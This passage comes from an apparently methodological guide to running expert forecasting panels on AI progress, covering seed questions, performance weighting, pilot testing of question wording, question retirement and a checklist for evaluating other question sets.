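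Seed questions also take up experts' time. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 questions of interest. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel needs eight minutes per question. At that rate, 15 seed questions would take two hours, though they would go faster without written rationales. A panel that meets repeatedly can avoid spending most of this time, because its own short-term questions become seed questions once they resolve.

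Recent work on AI risk has not settled how to do this. The cyber risk project gave its experts simple calibration exercises and had superforecasters question their reasoning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that qualified experts are scarce and expensive to consult. It discusses using language models instead, but says that checking their estimates against real outcomes is an unresolved problem. Human experts' estimates aren't a firm standard for comparison either, because groups of experts disagree.

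*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's performance weights to a panel of language models. Equal weighting did well when every model was strong. Performance weights helped when the panel included unreliable models, particularly if they were unreliable only in some subjects. If the same is true of people, a carefully selected panel has less to gain from weighting than an open one.

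### Whether near accuracy predicts distant accuracy

Cooke's method relies on the assumption that people who do well on seed questions will do well on the questions of interest. The tests above support this for seed questions held back from the same set, but those questions are much more alike than a question about next month's benchmark score and one about the state of mathematics in 2035. Skill doesn't always transfer even between similar tasks. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

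No one can test the assumption on AI forecasts for 2035 or 2040 until those years arrive. Murphy and colleagues chose a range of dates partly so that they could eventually compare the two. For now they have indirect evidence from 832 members of the public, whose accuracy they knew from 24 earlier questions on matters such as the weather and Meta's share price. They split the group into a more accurate half and a less accurate half and compared 68 forecasts about AI. The two halves didn't differ significantly on 50% of the forecasts, while the more accurate half expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. Weighting the public by past accuracy would therefore not shift the AI forecasts consistently in either direction, but this doesn't show which half will turn out to be right.

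A good score on a near question may also have little to do with understanding AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave AI only a 2% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. As he reads the question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The Institute waits at least two years after publication before doing so. Under this reading, the proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028.

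On that reading, Todd's 7% for the same deadline earns an excellent Brier score of 0.005 instead of 0.86. Mayland would score even better, but he would earn that score by reading the prize rules. His 40% for 2030 is a better guide to what he expected from AI.

For these reasons, performance weights are easier to justify for questions about the next year or two than for questions about the distant future. For 2035, a team should treat the weighted forecast as a check on the equally weighted one.

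### Pilot tests

Hanea and Nane strongly recommend a dry run, in which one or two specialists read all the documents, comment on every question and estimate how long the survey will take. Anyone who helps with the seed questions can't serve on the panel, because they know the answers.

Two testers can easily miss a serious problem. The panel's discarded question about AI in school lessons had been extensively vetted, but Murphy and colleagues learned only after the survey that forecasters had read it in opposite ways. If half of all readers understand a question one way and half the other, two testers will read it the same way half the time, and the ambiguity will go unnoticed. With five testers, the chance that all agree is about 6%. Rarer misreadings are harder to catch. If one reader in five misreads a question, about a third of the time none of the five testers will. Testers should also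 restate each question in their own words, since a numerical answer alone won't show how they understood it.

Mayland warns that with a badly defined question, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". His check of a question about self-driving taxis is a useful model for testers. The background information put their share of US ride-hailing trips at 0.27%. He looked at how the organisers had calculated this figure and found that it covered only Waymo, which reports its data fairly openly. By 2030 the answer may depend on Tesla, Uber and other companies that may not report theirs as openly. A tester who tries to work out today's answer using the question's own rules will often find this kind of gap.

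Language models could do some of this testing before any person spends time on the survey. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a Delphi study in which models play both the experts and the mediator. Because the organisers specify every input, they can repeat the exercise with one phrase changed and see whether the estimates move. This could expose contradictions and sensitive wording. Simulated answers are weaker evidence of how people will read a question. The cyber risk project's simulated experts closely matched only one of the two groups of human experts they were compared with.

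The pilot should also include the analysis. Some of Murphy and colleagues' panellists forecast future FrontierMath scores below the 19% AI had already achieved, and the organisers raised those answers to 19%. Such corrections affected fewer than 1% of forecasts, but it is better to write the rules for them before seeing whose forecasts they will change.

### Keeping or replacing questions over time

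Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat some questions every year and ask others only once, to respond to new events. Keeping a question unchanged lets them track how beliefs change, but they may need to replace it to ask about what matters now. For example, the 2025 forecasts for FrontierMath in 2030 are an interesting record, but they would learn little by asking again now that the benchmark is saturated.

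A team can preserve most of the series by asking the old and new questions together in one survey before dropping the old one. Suppose the median expert expects 96% on the old benchmark and 40% on its harder replacement. Readers will then know that the drop came from the change of test, not from a loss of confidence in AI. The same method works for replacing a question with flawed wording. The team should mark the change on any chart and compare only the people who answered both surveys, because a change in who responds can look like a change of opinion.

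Experts' task can change over time even if a question's wording stays the same. A question about 2030 requires a five-year forecast in 2025 and a two-year forecast in 2028, so experts' ranges should narrow even if they have learned nothing new about how AI develops. A question about "three years from now" always requires a three-year forecast, but its answers refer to a different year each time. A panel can use the first kind to track how its view of a particular date changes, and the second to check whether it expects faster progress than it used to.

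It helps to decide in advance when to retire a question, for example when the best score passes 90% or the source stops publishing. Otherwise organisers may be tempted to keep the questions their panel did well on.

### A checklist for someone else's question set

Most of these checks require only the published questions and a description of the method.

| What to check | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
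| What is the target, and who will use the forecast? | The authors never state a target, or choose one after seeing the answers. |
| Which drivers of the target have no question? | Every question is about capability, and none is about cost, adoption or regulation. |
| How many separate developments do the questions track? | One impressive new model would change most of the answers. |
| When do the questions resolve? | None resolves before the decision, or none looks beyond next year. |
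| Could a stranger settle each question? | The rules name no source, or depend on a body with its own delays. |
| How long did experts spend, and how many dropped out? | The report gives neither figure, or experts had only a minute or two per question. |
| Who tested the questions? | Only the authors read them before the survey opened. |
| How did the organisers combine the answers? | They publish only a weighted result, and one or two experts hold nearly all the weight. |
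| What were the seed questions? | There were fewer than about 15, or they all depended on the same event. |
| What has changed since the last survey? | A trend line runs straight through a change in wording or membership. |
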